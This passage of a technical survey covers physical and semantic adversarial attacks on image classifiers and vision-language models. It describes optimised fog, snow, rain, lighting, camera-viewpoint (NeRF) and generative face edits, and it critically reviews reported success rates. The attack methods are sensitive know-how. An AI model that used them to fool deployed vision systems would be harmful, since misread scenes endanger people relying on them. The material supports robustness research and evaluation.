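The scene fixes J and d, so the attacker can vary only A and β. *AdvHaze* (Gao, Guo et al., 2021) tested two versions of this attack on ImageNet classifiers. It took the distances from MiDaS, a neural network that estimates depth from a single photograph. These distances are relative, not in metres, so its β does not correspond to a particular visibility.

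The first version uses one A and one β for the whole image, as in evenly spread haze. The second lets both vary from pixel to pixel, which gives 50,176 values of each, or more than 100,000 parameters, for a 224 by 224 image. If β could take any value at every pixel, the distances d would no longer matter, because the formula uses only the product β · d, which the attacker could then set freely.

Gao and colleagues therefore limited the second version in three ways. They blurred both maps with Gaussian filters, since real haze varies gradually. They gave all three colour channels the same A, to avoid tinted haze. They also started from A = 0.9 and β = 0.1 and took ten gradient steps of 0.01, so A stayed between 0.8 and 1.0 and β between 0 and 0.2. Distance still has some effect within these limits, since the densest haze lets through 82% of an object's light at a distance of 1 but less than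 2% at 20.

| Network | Success rate, uniform haze | Success rate, varying haze |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 2.9% | 99.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 5.4% | 99.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 8.2% | 96.4% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 9.1% | 99.95% |

Gao and colleagues define the success rate as misclassified images divided by all images. But an ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 24% of unaltered ImageNet images wrong, so a success rate of 5.4% is possible only if they had already removed the images it got wrong before any alteration.

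The rates for uniform haze are probably too low. Gao and colleagues concluded that it is hard to build an attack from only two parameters, A and β, but they searched for values by gradient, the method that did worst in Engstrom and colleagues' tests on rotations. Trying every combination of 11 values of A and 21 values of β would take only 231 runs of the classifier per image and would come close to the true worst case.

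The high rates for varying haze are weak evidence of how classifiers handle real fog, because each pattern is computed for one picture and one network, and natural haze would almost never take that shape by chance. The patterns transferred to other networks to some extent. Haze built on ResNet-50 fooled the other three networks 43% to 46% of the time, and haze built on Inception-v3 fooled the others 20% to 27%. All four networks date from 2018 or earlier, and no one appears to have repeated the test on newer classifiers.

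### Random weather in ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C is the usual benchmark for how well classifiers handle ordinary bad weather. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption, including snow, frost and fog, to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions do not depend on the classifier, so the benchmark measures average error rather than worst-case error.

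Its fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm rather than the scattering formula. The algorithm sets values at the corners of a square, gives the centre the average of the corners plus a random offset, does the same for the middle of each side, and repeats on smaller squares with smaller offsets. This produces a cloudy texture that differs for every picture and ignores distance. Ignoring distance is not reasonable for fog, though it is for frost, which forms on the lens or window.

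To score a network on one kind of damage, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates over the five severities, divide by the same sum for AlexNet, and multiply by 100. The table's column for unaltered images shows ordinary error rates divided by AlexNet's in the same way.

| Network | Unaltered | Fog | Frost | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 63 | 75 | 86 | 89 |
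| ResNet-18 | 69 | 78 | 84 | 86 |
| ResNet-50 | 55 | 66 | 75 | 78 |

ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean pictures but 78% as many in snow, so it lost much of its advantage in bad weather. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness relative to clean accuracy had hardly changed between the two networks.

The score weights all five severities equally, however often each occurs, so it is better for comparing networks than for predicting how often a network will fail in use.

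### Choosing the worst fog and snow

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) developed fog and snow attacks in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. The fog attack optimises the diamond-square algorithm's parameters, which ImageNet-C draws at random. The snow attack places flakes at random and optimises their brightness and direction. Both use the classifier's gradient over 200 steps to push the image towards a randomly chosen wrong label.

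The optimised snow was often fainter than the random snow it started from, because a few well-placed light flakes harmed the classifier more than heavy snow did.

Kang and colleagues studied how classifiers handle attacks they were not trained on. This meant comparing attacks whose strengths have different units, so they calibrated each attack. In their tests, fog strength runs from 128 to 8,192 and snow strength from 0.0625 to 8.

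1. Train networks on the attack itself, at many strengths.
2. Set the lowest strength where such a network does almost as well as an ordinary network does on clean images.
3. Set the highest strength where its accuracy falls below 25%, or where the images begin to confuse people.
4. Choose six strengths from this range.
5. Add up the tested network's accuracy at the six strengths, divide by the best sum that training on the attack achieved, and multiply by 100.

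Networks trained on fog still classified 64.7% of images correctly at the strongest fog setting. Since this is well above 25%, the scale was probably capped because of human confusion, so the strongest fog may be close to the point where people also misread the images.

In tests on 100 ImageNet classes, an ordinary ResNet-50 was 94.2% accurate on clean images. Its fog score of 15.8 works out at an average accuracy of about 12% over the six attack strengths, and its snow score of 11.9 at about 8%.

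| Network | Clean accuracy | Fog score | Snow score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.2% | 15.8 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 trained on randomly mixed, altered images (AugMix) | 95.1% | 28.6 | 24.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 95.9% | 14.1 | 12.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 trained on about a billion more images | 97.1% | 26.2 | 20.3 |

Kang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 against Euclidean pixel noise with a budget of about 9.4, roughly three times the usual one. Its average score over six attacks rose from 14.0 to 50.7, and its clean accuracy fell from 86.7% to 76.8%. Fog was the only attack against which this kind of training did not help substantially. One likely reason is that fog changes large areas smoothly, whereas noise training teaches a network to ignore fine detail.

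Training against stronger noise could even reduce robustness to other attacks. As the maximum-norm training budget rose from 4 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, the score against maximum-norm noise rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average over the six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. A developer who tested only with pixel noise would have missed this decline.

### Newer networks and snow

In 2023 Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues revised *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* and expanded it to nineteen attacks. The main score is the average accuracy under eight of them, including snow, at medium strength. Fog is now one of the eleven attacks outside the main score. The new snow attack optimises the brightness of each flake and limits the Euclidean norm of all the flake values together to 15.

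| Network | Training against noise | Clean accuracy | Average over eight attacks | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50 | maximum norm, 8/255 | 54.5% | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Euclidean, 5 | 56.1% | 13.9% | 15.4% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | none | 86.3% | 17.7% | 0.7% |
| ConvNeXt-base | maximum norm, 4/255 | 76.1% | 22.3% | 30.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | none | 86.1% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

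Larger and newer networks did better on average across the eight attacks, but not always against snow. ConvNeXt-V2-huge scored 0.7% against snow, barely more than the old ResNet-50. Training against pixel noise helped much more, probably because snowflakes with a limited total brightness resemble sparse noise.

DINOv2, which Meta trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, did best overall without any noise training, but its 14.2% on snow may overstate its robustness. It kept 15.3% accuracy under ordinary projected gradient descent with pixel noise of up to 4/255, but 0.0% under a stronger combination of pixel-norm attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues did not run a comparably stronger version of the snow attack.

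They also tested random snow to see how much the search adds, and it barely affected any network. They then used the search to build snow against one network and tested it on others, using 1,000 images.

| Network | Clean | Random snow | Snow built on ResNet-50 | Snow built on the network itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 74.8% | – | 3.1% |
| ViT-small | 78.5% | 78.6% | 55.5% | 0.8% |
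| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 82.1% | 81.4% | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Swin-small, trained against noise | 71.1% | 71.7% | 48.4% | 3.4% |

An attacker without access to the target model can still lower its accuracy by 16 to 23 points by generating the snow with a ResNet-50. The last row is hard to reconcile with the 30.2% for the noise-trained ConvNeXt-base. The two experiments seem to have used different settings, because the same ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 1.6% over the eight attacks in one and 13.2% in the other. The protection from noise training may therefore depend heavily on the network and the strength of the snow.

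Random search beat gradient-based search on rotations but failed here. With 1,000 random settings per image, average accuracy under attack was still 74.1%, compared with 7.2% for gradient-based search. A snowfall has too many flake values for random draws to find a combination that fools the classifier.

Kaufmann and colleagues also checked whether people could still recognise the pictures. Four paid raters chose a label for each image from a list, and the majority decided. The majority label was correct for 95.4% of clean images and 90.0% of snowy ones, so most subjects remain recognisable in snow of this strength. The study did not cover fog.

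Models that are more resistant to random weather can be less resistant to weather chosen by an attacker. The next table compares the average ImageNet-C score over all 15 kinds of damage (lower is better) with accuracy under the eight optimised attacks (higher is better).

| ResNet-50 version | ImageNet-C score | Accuracy under the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.7 | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 3.5% |
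| DeepAugment, which trains on images distorted by other networks | 61.1 | 3.0% |
| Trained against Euclidean noise | 89.0 | 13.9% |

Noise training made the network worse at ordinary bad conditions and better at the worst ones.

### Rain

Raindrops appear as streaks in photographs because they fall during the camera's exposure. *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) simulates this process. The method scatters bright dots at random over an empty image, shifts them in many small steps along one direction, and takes a weighted sum of the shifted copies. This produces a layer of streaks, which is added to the photograph.

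Each stage is differentiable, so the attack can use the classifier's gradient to adjust the brightness of the dots, the direction of the fall, and the weights that make each streak bright or smooth. Zhai and colleagues limit the number of dots and the size of the direction and weight values, run a fixed number of gradient steps, and keep the image with the highest loss.

A 224 by 224 pixel image with one dot for every hundred pixels would have about 500 streaks, each with its own brightness. This gives the attacker much more freedom than real rain, where no one controls individual drops. The streaks also only add light, while a real drop bends light from the scene behind it and can look darker than a bright sky. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the scene's lighting and treated streaks as too thin for reflection and refraction to matter.

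*A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent rain attack, which targets CLIP models. Six numbers set the brightness, density, length, width, direction and blur of the rain across the whole picture, and the program uses them to draw streaks at several sizes. The result is much closer to what weather could produce than 500 separately tuned streaks.

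The attack has two stages. In the first, it mixes a fixed rain layer R into the photograph I with a weight w between 0.02 and 0.7:

(1 − w) · I + w · R

The search chooses w to shrink the gap between CLIP's scores for the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label. In the second stage, CMA-ES (the search method used in the Illumination Transformation Attack) tunes the six rain parameters together with a few soft lights. The goal is for a wrong label to outscore the correct one by a set margin. Penalties discourage large changes in structure and brightness.

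The first stage has the same form as the fog formula, with t = 1 − w and the rain layer in place of A. At w = 0.7, a contrast of 0.4 shrinks to 0.12 wherever the rain layer is uniform. This is a larger reduction than in the worked fog example, and the contrast shrinks by the same factor at every distance. A penalty discourages high values of w, so most images may have been much clearer than this.

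Hu and colleagues' attack also changes the lighting. It multiplies the picture's brightness at each point by 0.5 + 0.5 · L, where L is the light at that point, so any area that no lamp reaches loses half its brightness. They report that both the lighting and the mix of drop sizes contribute substantially to the damage.

They used the same 300 COCO photographs and four CLIP models as the Illumination Transformation Attack. The table gives accuracy.

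| Images | OpenCLIP (B) | MetaCLIP (L) | EVA-CLIP (G) | OpenAI CLIP (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| Illumination Transformation Attack | 46% | 64% | 84% | 51% |
| Rain and light | 35% | 42% | 58% | 54% |

Rain did more damage than relighting alone on three of the four models, but less than Zhao and colleagues' coloured triangle on all four. Caption scores also fell by 22 to 34 points across six versions of LLaVA, OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP's score fell from 76.5% to 42.9%. As with relighting, the shared CLIP-family encoders make this transfer easier.

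The comparison doesn't include random rain of the same strength, so, as with relighting, much of the accuracy loss could come from the degraded picture rather than from the search. An attacker can also ask a text-guided image editor to add the weather, but then loses explicit control over properties such as density and direction.

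## Changes of viewpoint

Changing the viewpoint of a photograph takes more information than relighting it, which requires an estimate of the shapes in the scene, or adding fog, which requires an estimate of the distances. The new picture may show sides of the object that the original did not, so the attacker needs a full 3D description of the object, either a ready-made model or a reconstruction from many photographs. Because the attack changes only the viewpoint, anyone who can walk around the object with a phone may be able to reproduce it.

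### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

For *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best, each matching an ImageNet class. Twenty were vehicles, and most of the rest were street objects, such as a traffic light and a parking meter. The researchers first rendered each object from 36 ordinary angles. Inception-v3 labelled 83.2% of these images correctly, compared with 77.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the rendering itself did not make the objects hard to classify.

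Six numbers describe an object's pose. Three are angles: yaw turns an upright object left or right, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tips it sideways. The other three set its position in front of the camera. The researchers drew all six at random, allowing every rotation and any position within a set depth range that kept the object's centre in the picture. They rendered three million poses per object, a million under each of three lighting settings. For the median object, Inception-v3 classified only 3.09% of these poses correctly. Accuracy ranged from 0.3% for the jeep to 49.9% for the umbrella.

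The remaining 97% is not an attack success rate in the usual sense, because the allowed range included poses that people might not recognise either. The positions spanned 28 units of depth, while the ordinary views placed the object 4, 6 or 8 units away. An object looks about one-seventh as wide at 28 units as at 4. Correct answers clustered at short distances. Alcorn and colleagues did not measure in how many of the poses people could recognise the object, and they describe classifying an object in an arbitrary pose as an ill-posed task.

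Their second test is better evidence. For each object, they took 100 poses that the network had classified correctly and redrew one of the six numbers 100 times, keeping the other five fixed. The table gives medians across the objects.

| What changed | Share of new poses misclassified | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.2° |
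| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |

A tilt of 8 degrees rarely stops people from recognising a fire engine. Testing a hundred random values leaves gaps, so a finer search might find even smaller changes that fool the classifier.

Round objects were easier for the network to classify. It misclassified 4% to 5% of poses for three soccer balls, 47% for a volleyball, and 48% for a ping-pong ball. Many of the wrong labels for the last two were reasonable, such as "golf ball" for the ping-pong ball. Balls may be easier because they have nearly the same outline from every side, but the training photographs may also have shown soccer balls from more angles.

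### Random and gradient search over poses

Alcorn and colleagues also tried to make the network output a chosen wrong label. For each object they used the 50 wrong labels that random poses had produced most often, so these were fairly easy targets. They compared three search methods, each starting from the best of 300 random poses.

| Search | Share of attempts that reached the target label |
|---|---|
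| More random poses | 78% |
| Gradient estimated from pairs of renderings | 92% |
| Gradient from a differentiable renderer | 32% |

The second search estimates the gradient from two renderings per parameter, as Zeng and colleagues did for lighting. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree are close together. This gives nine parameters, and so 18 renderings per step. The third search uses a different renderer with noisy gradients and a slightly different set-up, so its 32% is not directly comparable.

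Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient search did worse than ten random tries for two-dimensional rotations of a photograph. Here, gradient search did better than random search, probably because it started from a good random pose and so avoided getting stuck at a poor local maximum.

Alcorn and colleagues then tested other models on poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. AlexNet also misclassified 99.7% of purely random poses, so the choice of poses made almost no difference, and its error rate is weak evidence of transfer. The result for YOLOv3, a model that locates and labels objects in a larger picture, is more informative. On 13 objects, it was right on 81.0% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently classified correctly and on 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified.

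Such poses occur in real photographs too. The researchers collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 misclassified and posed their 3D models to match. For photographs that showed an unusual pose, the network also misclassified 98.3% of the matching renderings.

Retraining helped mainly with the objects used in training. Alcorn and colleagues added 1,300 misclassified renderings of each object to AlexNet's training set. The error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. For seven other objects from the same classes, such as a different school bus, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The retraining used only 30 objects, and the researchers suspected that more 3D models would help.

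### Rebuilding a real object from photographs

A 3D model from a marketplace differs from a real object, such as a bus in the street. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) closed this gap with a neural radiance field, or NeRF, a small neural network that stores one object or scene. The network takes a point in space and a viewing direction as input, and outputs a colour c and a density τ, which measures how strongly that point blocks light.

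To compute a pixel, the program follows a straight line from the camera through that pixel and samples points along it. With δ_i for the distance from point i to the next, the colour of the pixel is

c₁α₁T₁ + c₂α₂T₂ + … + c_Nα_NT_N

where α_i = 1 − exp(−τ_i δ_i) is the share of light that point i blocks, and T_i = exp(−(τ₁δ₁ + … + τ_(i−1)δ_(i−1))) is the share that gets through everything in front of it. The exponential is the same as in the fog formula, with a density that varies from point to point.

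For example, three points 0.1 apart on a line might have densities 0, 5 and 50, as if the line crossed empty air, a thin veil and a solid wall. The veil blocks 39% of the light and the wall blocks nearly all of the remaining 61%. If the veil's red value is 0.9 and the wall's is 0.2, the pixel's red value is about 0.39 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.2, or 0.47.

Training compares the computed pixels with real photographs taken from known positions and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference. The trained NeRF can then render the object from new positions. Dong and colleagues used 100 images per object.

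### Six camera parameters and a region of bad views

The attacker moves the camera, with θ here meaning only one of the six parameters. Together they form v = (ψ, θ, φ, Δx, Δy, Δz), three angles and three shifts. Dong and colleagues set limits meant to keep the object recognisable:

- ψ, which circles the object, could take any value.
- θ, which rotates the picture in its own plane, stayed within 30 degrees either way.
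- φ, which tips the view up or down, ran from 20 to 160 degrees.
- The camera started 4 units from the object's centre and could shift by up to 1 unit along that line and 0.5 units in the other two directions.

An attacker could search for the single worst v, but two practical problems stand in the way. Nobody can hold a camera at exactly the computed position, and a NeRF image differs slightly from a photograph. A view that fools the classifier only because of a flaw in the reconstruction will fail in reality. Both problems are smaller if a whole region of neighbouring views fools the classifier, so Dong and colleagues looked for a probability distribution p over viewpoints. They

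maximise E[L(R(v), y)] + λ · H(p) over all p

E is the average over viewpoints drawn from p, R(v) is the rendered image, L is the classifier's loss and y is the correct label. H(p) is the entropy of the distribution, which increases as the distribution spreads out, and λ sets the weight of the entropy term. Without this term, the distribution would shrink to a point, because an average loss can never exceed the loss at the single worst view.

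For each of the six viewpoint parameters, the attack draws a number u from a normal distribution and uses tanh to map it into the parameter's allowed range, as the Illumination Transformation Attack does for its lights. The search adjusts twelve numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each parameter.

### Search gradients

The rendering formula is differentiable, so in principle the chain rule could carry the gradient from the classifier's loss back to the camera, as it did for the lights in Liu and colleagues' renderer. But backpropagating through a whole picture of 400 by 400 pixels takes more than 300 GB of graphics memory, because the program must keep the intermediate results of every network evaluation. The picture has 160,000 lines of sight with 128 points on each, which requires about 20 million evaluations. Without gradients, the program can render the picture piece by piece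 and discard the intermediate results.

Dong and colleagues instead used search gradients, which need only the loss of each rendered image. Write each sample as u = μ + σε, where ε comes from a standard bell curve. The average loss is a sum over samples weighted by their probability, and μ affects only the probabilities. Differentiating those gives

gradient with respect to μ = E[L · ε] / σ

gradient with respect to σ = E[L · (ε² − 1)] / σ

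Suppose two samples, ε = 1 and ε = −1, have losses of 3 and 1. The average of L · ε is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which is positive, so μ moves towards the first sample. The second formula widens the distribution when samples far from the centre have high losses and narrows it when samples near the centre have high losses.

The search renders 50 viewpoints in each of 100 rounds, or 5,000 images per object. It needs only the loss from the classifier, so a black-box attacker who can see probabilities could run it. The program calculates the entropy gradient from μ, σ and the samples, without rendering. The published update multiplies the loss part of the gradient by roughly σ² to stabilise the search but, oddly, leaves the entropy part unscaled, so when σ is small, the entropy's effective weight relative to the loss is greater than λ.

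### How often the viewpoints fooled the classifiers

The main test used 100 synthetic 3D models so that the researchers could render the original model from the chosen view and check whether the attack depended on flaws in the NeRF. The table gives the share of images misclassified, with λ = 0.01.

| Network and freedom of the camera | Random views | Views from the learned distribution | Central view, NeRF | Central view, original model |
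|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, shifts only | 38% | 55% | 67% | 46% |
| ResNet-50, rotations only | 52% | 84% | 96% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, both | 54% | 89% | 98% | 91% |
| ViT-B/16, shifts only | 26% | 43% | 59% | 32% |
| ViT-B/16, rotations only | 46% | 79% | 91% | 85% |
| ViT-B/16, both | 48% | 82% | 92% | 88% |

Dong and colleagues call these attack success rates, but the two networks already misclassified about 20% of ordinary views of the same objects, so the attack caused only part of each figure. As with flat pictures, rotation did much more harm than shifting.

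The column for random views gives an average over 100 views per object. The original table labels it "random search", but an attacker who searches at random would keep the worst of the 100. Since the classifier misclassifies half of all random views, that attacker would probably find an error for nearly every object. ViewFool's advantage is that it finds a region where the classifier misclassifies almost nine views in ten, which an attacker with an unsteady camera needs.

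The entropy term widened that region. For ResNet-50, the spread of ψ rose from 4.6 degrees with λ = 0 to 21.6 degrees with λ = 0.01. On images of the original models, the error rate at the central view rose from 87% to 91% for ResNet-50 and from 77% to 88% for ViT-B/16. Each percentage point is one object and the researchers ran the experiment once, so the four-point gain could be due to chance, but the eleven-point gain is more convincing.

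Limiting the camera's movement lowered the error rate but left it high. When Dong and colleagues allowed only rotations and cut every range to a quarter, with ψ within 45 degrees of the front, ResNet-50's error rate was 79%, compared with 96% with the full ranges. With ψ and φ fixed, so that the camera could only turn, shift and zoom the flat view, the rate was 85%, compared with 98% when neither was fixed.

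Viewpoints computed against ResNet-50 also fooled nine other networks, with error rates from 60% for Swin-B, a vision transformer, to 90% for MLP-Mixer. Much of this transfer may reflect the general difficulty of unusual angles, since ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 misclassified about half of all random views. The transfer results do not include the nine networks' error rates on random views, which would show whether this is so.

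### With a real camera

For the physical test, Dong and colleagues placed eight objects on white paper to simplify the background and took 100 pictures of each with a handheld phone. Existing software estimated the camera position for each picture. After training a NeRF and finding the adversarial viewpoint, they filmed each object by hand around that viewpoint and ran ResNet-50 on 100 frames.

| Object | Frames misclassified |
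|---|---|
| Warplane, first | 100% |
| Warplane, second | 81% |
| Pineapple | 95% |
| School bus | 100% |
| Keyboard | 100% |
| Shoe | 100% |
| French loaf | 99% |
| Orange | 0% |

The network classified the school bus as a "harmonica" and the keyboard as a "crossword". The attack failed completely on the orange, as Alcorn and colleagues' attack did on soccer balls. In a second set of trials without the white paper, a chair, a keyboard, a street sign and a traffic light also fooled the network, though the researchers show only example pictures for these. Eight objects are a small sample, and without matching film from random angles, we can't tell how much the search contributed. Still, the test is stronger than the physical light-projection trials, because the camera moved and the network still misclassified most frames.

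### Forty classifiers on ImageNet-V

Training the NeRF took about 6.5 hours per object on one graphics card, and the search took another 4.5 hours. Dong and colleagues published a fixed test set, ImageNet-V, so that others could skip these steps. It contains 10,000 images, 100 views of each of the 100 objects on a white background. They sampled the views from the distributions learned against ResNet-50.

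Most of the 40 classifiers tested were 70% to 80% accurate on ordinary views of the objects in ImageNet-V, but none exceeded 50% on ImageNet-V itself. The best were a large vision transformer that had learned by filling in hidden parts of images (49.9%) and Swin-L (47.4%). Within a family of networks, larger ones tended to do better. Networks trained against pixel noise did badly, and so did those trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, although these two methods had improved scores on the random weather effects in ImageNet-C.

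For every network except ResNet-50, ImageNet-V measures how well adversarial viewpoints transfer, not the worst case, so a search against the network itself would probably lower its score further. The dataset includes only rigid objects, which excludes animals, a large part of ImageNet.

### Whether an unusual view still shows the label

Dong and colleagues chose the camera limits to keep the objects recognisable and judged the resulting images "natural and recognizable for humans", but they did not test this with viewers. Some of the views show an object upside down or from directly above, so people might not recognise it.

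Other experiments are fairly reassuring. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) measured how well people name objects in upright or unusual poses under limited viewing time.

| Viewing time | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |

People who could look as long as they liked recognised almost everything, so an unusual pose usually preserves the label. With a glimpse of 40 milliseconds they failed on about three in ten, and their errors differed from the networks'. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) cites older psychology experiments in which recognition time grew in proportion to the angle between an object and its upright position. The paper suggests that the brain keeps processing a difficult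 image for longer, whereas an ordinary network takes the same time on every image. The experimenters chose these poses, and an attack that searches for the worst view might find harder ones.

Some viewpoints hide what an object is. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) distinguished two kinds of difficult viewpoint in *Not all Views are Created Equal*. In an accidental view, the camera lines up with the object in a way that hides its shape, as when a painting seen edge-on looks like a thin line. A rare view shows the shape clearly, but from a side that seldom appears in training photographs.

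The researchers sorted views automatically, using nine image models. They flagged a view as unstable if a slight camera movement greatly changed the model's internal description of the image, then split the unstable views into two clusters. The table gives CLIP's accuracy on a collection of household products, where the correct label had to be among its top five guesses, and on real photographs of 50 kinds of object, where it had to be the first.

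| Type of view | Household products, top five | Real photographs, first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 68.7% | 78.6% |
| Rare | 42.6% | 68.5% |
| Accidental | 3.0% | 48.4% |

An attacker who searches without limits would tend to find accidental views, where CLIP does worst and people may fail too. Counting such a view as a success would be the same mistake as turning a 6 into a 9. The sorting is imperfect. One person's labels agreed with it 69% of the time for CLIP and 78% on average, so some views in the last row may be recognisable. The rare views also differed between the nine models. On average, two models' lists of rare views shared 12% of their combined entries, compared with 52% for accidental views. Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute the rare cases to the biases of each model.

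### Vision-language models

Later models exceeded the 50% ceiling on ImageNet-V. *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong et al., 2024) tested CLIP and its successors, which learned from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images. The table gives the accuracy of the large versions on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on ImageNet-V and on ImageNet-V+, a later set of adversarial viewpoints. The last two rows are explained below.

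| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V | ImageNet-V+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 75.4% | 60.3% | 45.8% |
| OpenCLIP | 75.2% | 65.7% | 53.2% |
| EVA-CLIP | 79.6% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| MetaCLIP | 79.1% | 77.3% | 66.4% |
| OpenCLIP, tuned | 77.3% | 72.2% | 69.8% |
| MetaCLIP, tuned | 77.7% | 79.3% | 75.4% |

MetaCLIP nearly closed the gap on ImageNet-V, whose images target a network from 2015, but it still lost almost 13 points on ImageNet-V+. The first four models have the same architecture, so the differences between them come mainly from training data and method. The comparison does not isolate the effect of more varied photographs of objects, though they would be a natural explanation.

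Tuning trains CLIP further on 4.6 million captioned images that show nearly 100,000 objects from many sides. A captioning model wrote the text, and Ruan and colleagues gave it each object's correct category because it, too, misnamed objects seen from odd angles. The training adds a penalty to CLIP's usual matching of images and captions. For each object, it computes a central representation from all views, finds the five views whose representations lie farthest from it, and pulls those five closer. Adjusting only these outliers takes less computation than comparing every pair of views and disturbs the model less. Most of the original weights stay fixed.

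The gains on ImageNet-V+ probably overstate the benefit of tuning. The smallest OpenCLIP model gained 22.4 points there, but 7.5 on ImageNet-V, 5.9 on a set of real photographs with unusual poses and 2.4 on another viewpoint benchmark. The tuning images include a 3D collection from the same earlier work as ImageNet-V+, so the two may share objects. Tuning also reduced accuracy on some benchmarks, which the averages do not show. The smallest model fell from 75.8% to 65.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 61.0% to 50.3% on a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The large model lost 4.5 and 3.2 points on these two sets.

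The effect carried over weakly to models that generate text. LLaVA-1.5 processes images with OpenAI's CLIP, so Ruan and colleagues swapped in a tuned version and counted how often the captions matched the object's true category. For the larger LLaVA, the share rose from 32.5% to 40.9% on ImageNet-V+, but only from 60.8% to 61.9% on real photographs of unusual poses. Two versions of CLIP trained to resist pixel noise did worse than the original on both datasets, with 21% to 22% on ImageNet-V+. This is consistent with the poor results of noise-trained classifiers on ImageNet-V.

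### Attacks since 2024

A NeRF needs about 100 photographs of one object, which limits who can carry out the attack and on which objects. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed this requirement with a method that produces adversarial 3D changes of an object, such as turning or moving it, from a single ordinary photograph. They report that these changes mislead several vision-language models, can be reproduced with physical objects, and remain effective against different backgrounds. An attack that starts from one photograph has to fill in the object's hidden sides, so the physical reproduction matters more here than it did for ViewFool.

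Two papers from 2025 altered the scene instead of searching for a camera position. Both use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft coloured blobs and is faster than a NeRF. The colour of each blob can vary with the viewing direction, using the same spherical harmonics that Liu and colleagues used for light. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) uses this to hide a second appearance that shows only from certain angles. For example, a car can look normal from the ground and like asphalt from the air. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) carries out a similar attack without access to the target models and tests it on six object detectors, four of them versions of YOLO.

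These attacks pose a risk to anyone who trains or tests a vision system on scenes supplied by others. Not all of them are semantic attacks in Hosseini and Poovendran's sense. A person looking at the disguised car from the air would also see asphalt, so a detector that finds no car there makes no error that a person would avoid.

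## Attacks that edit images with generative models

A generative model trained on many photographs can put glasses on a photographed face or make the face look older, and it needs only the photograph and a few control values. A renderer cannot make these edits because it can change only the properties it has parameters for, such as the camera angle or the strength of a lamp.

Write G(x; a) for the image that the generator produces from the photograph x and the controls a. The attacker's problem keeps its earlier form:

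maximise L(G(x; a), y) over all allowed a

The generator G replaces the transformation T, and the controls a replace its parameters θ. Because G is a neural network, the attacker can pass the classifier's gradient back through it to the controls, as with a differentiable renderer. Relighting a photograph with IC-Light is one example, with a map of the light as the control.

A generator is less reliable than a renderer at changing only the intended attribute. If glasses and grey hair often appear together in the training photographs, increasing the "glasses" attribute may also turn the hair grey.

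### Adjusting the attributes of a face

In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues attacked a small network that classifies photographs of faces as male or female. The photographs came from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 faces labeled with attributes such as age and skin tone.

Some attacks edit faces with one of two existing kinds of generator, Fader Networks and AttGAN. A Fader Network compresses a face into a code, and a decoder turns the code back into a picture. During training, a second network is trained to predict an attribute, such as whether the person wears glasses, from the code, and the encoder learns to remove whatever reveals it. The decoder then has to take the attribute from a separate number, which can be adjusted to make the attribute stronger or weaker in the picture. AttGAN is trained with a classifier that checks whether the edited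 face has the requested attributes, and with a penalty for changing the face when no edit was requested. It does not require the code to be free of the attribute.

The search runs as follows.

1. Start with a list of numbers, one for each attribute the attacker may change.
2. Keep each number within its limits, which are −3 to 3 for the Fader Networks and −1 to 1 for AttGAN.
3. Generate the edited face and run the classifier on it.
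4. Stop if the label has changed.
5. Otherwise compute the loss, which is max(0, score of the correct label − highest score of any other label).
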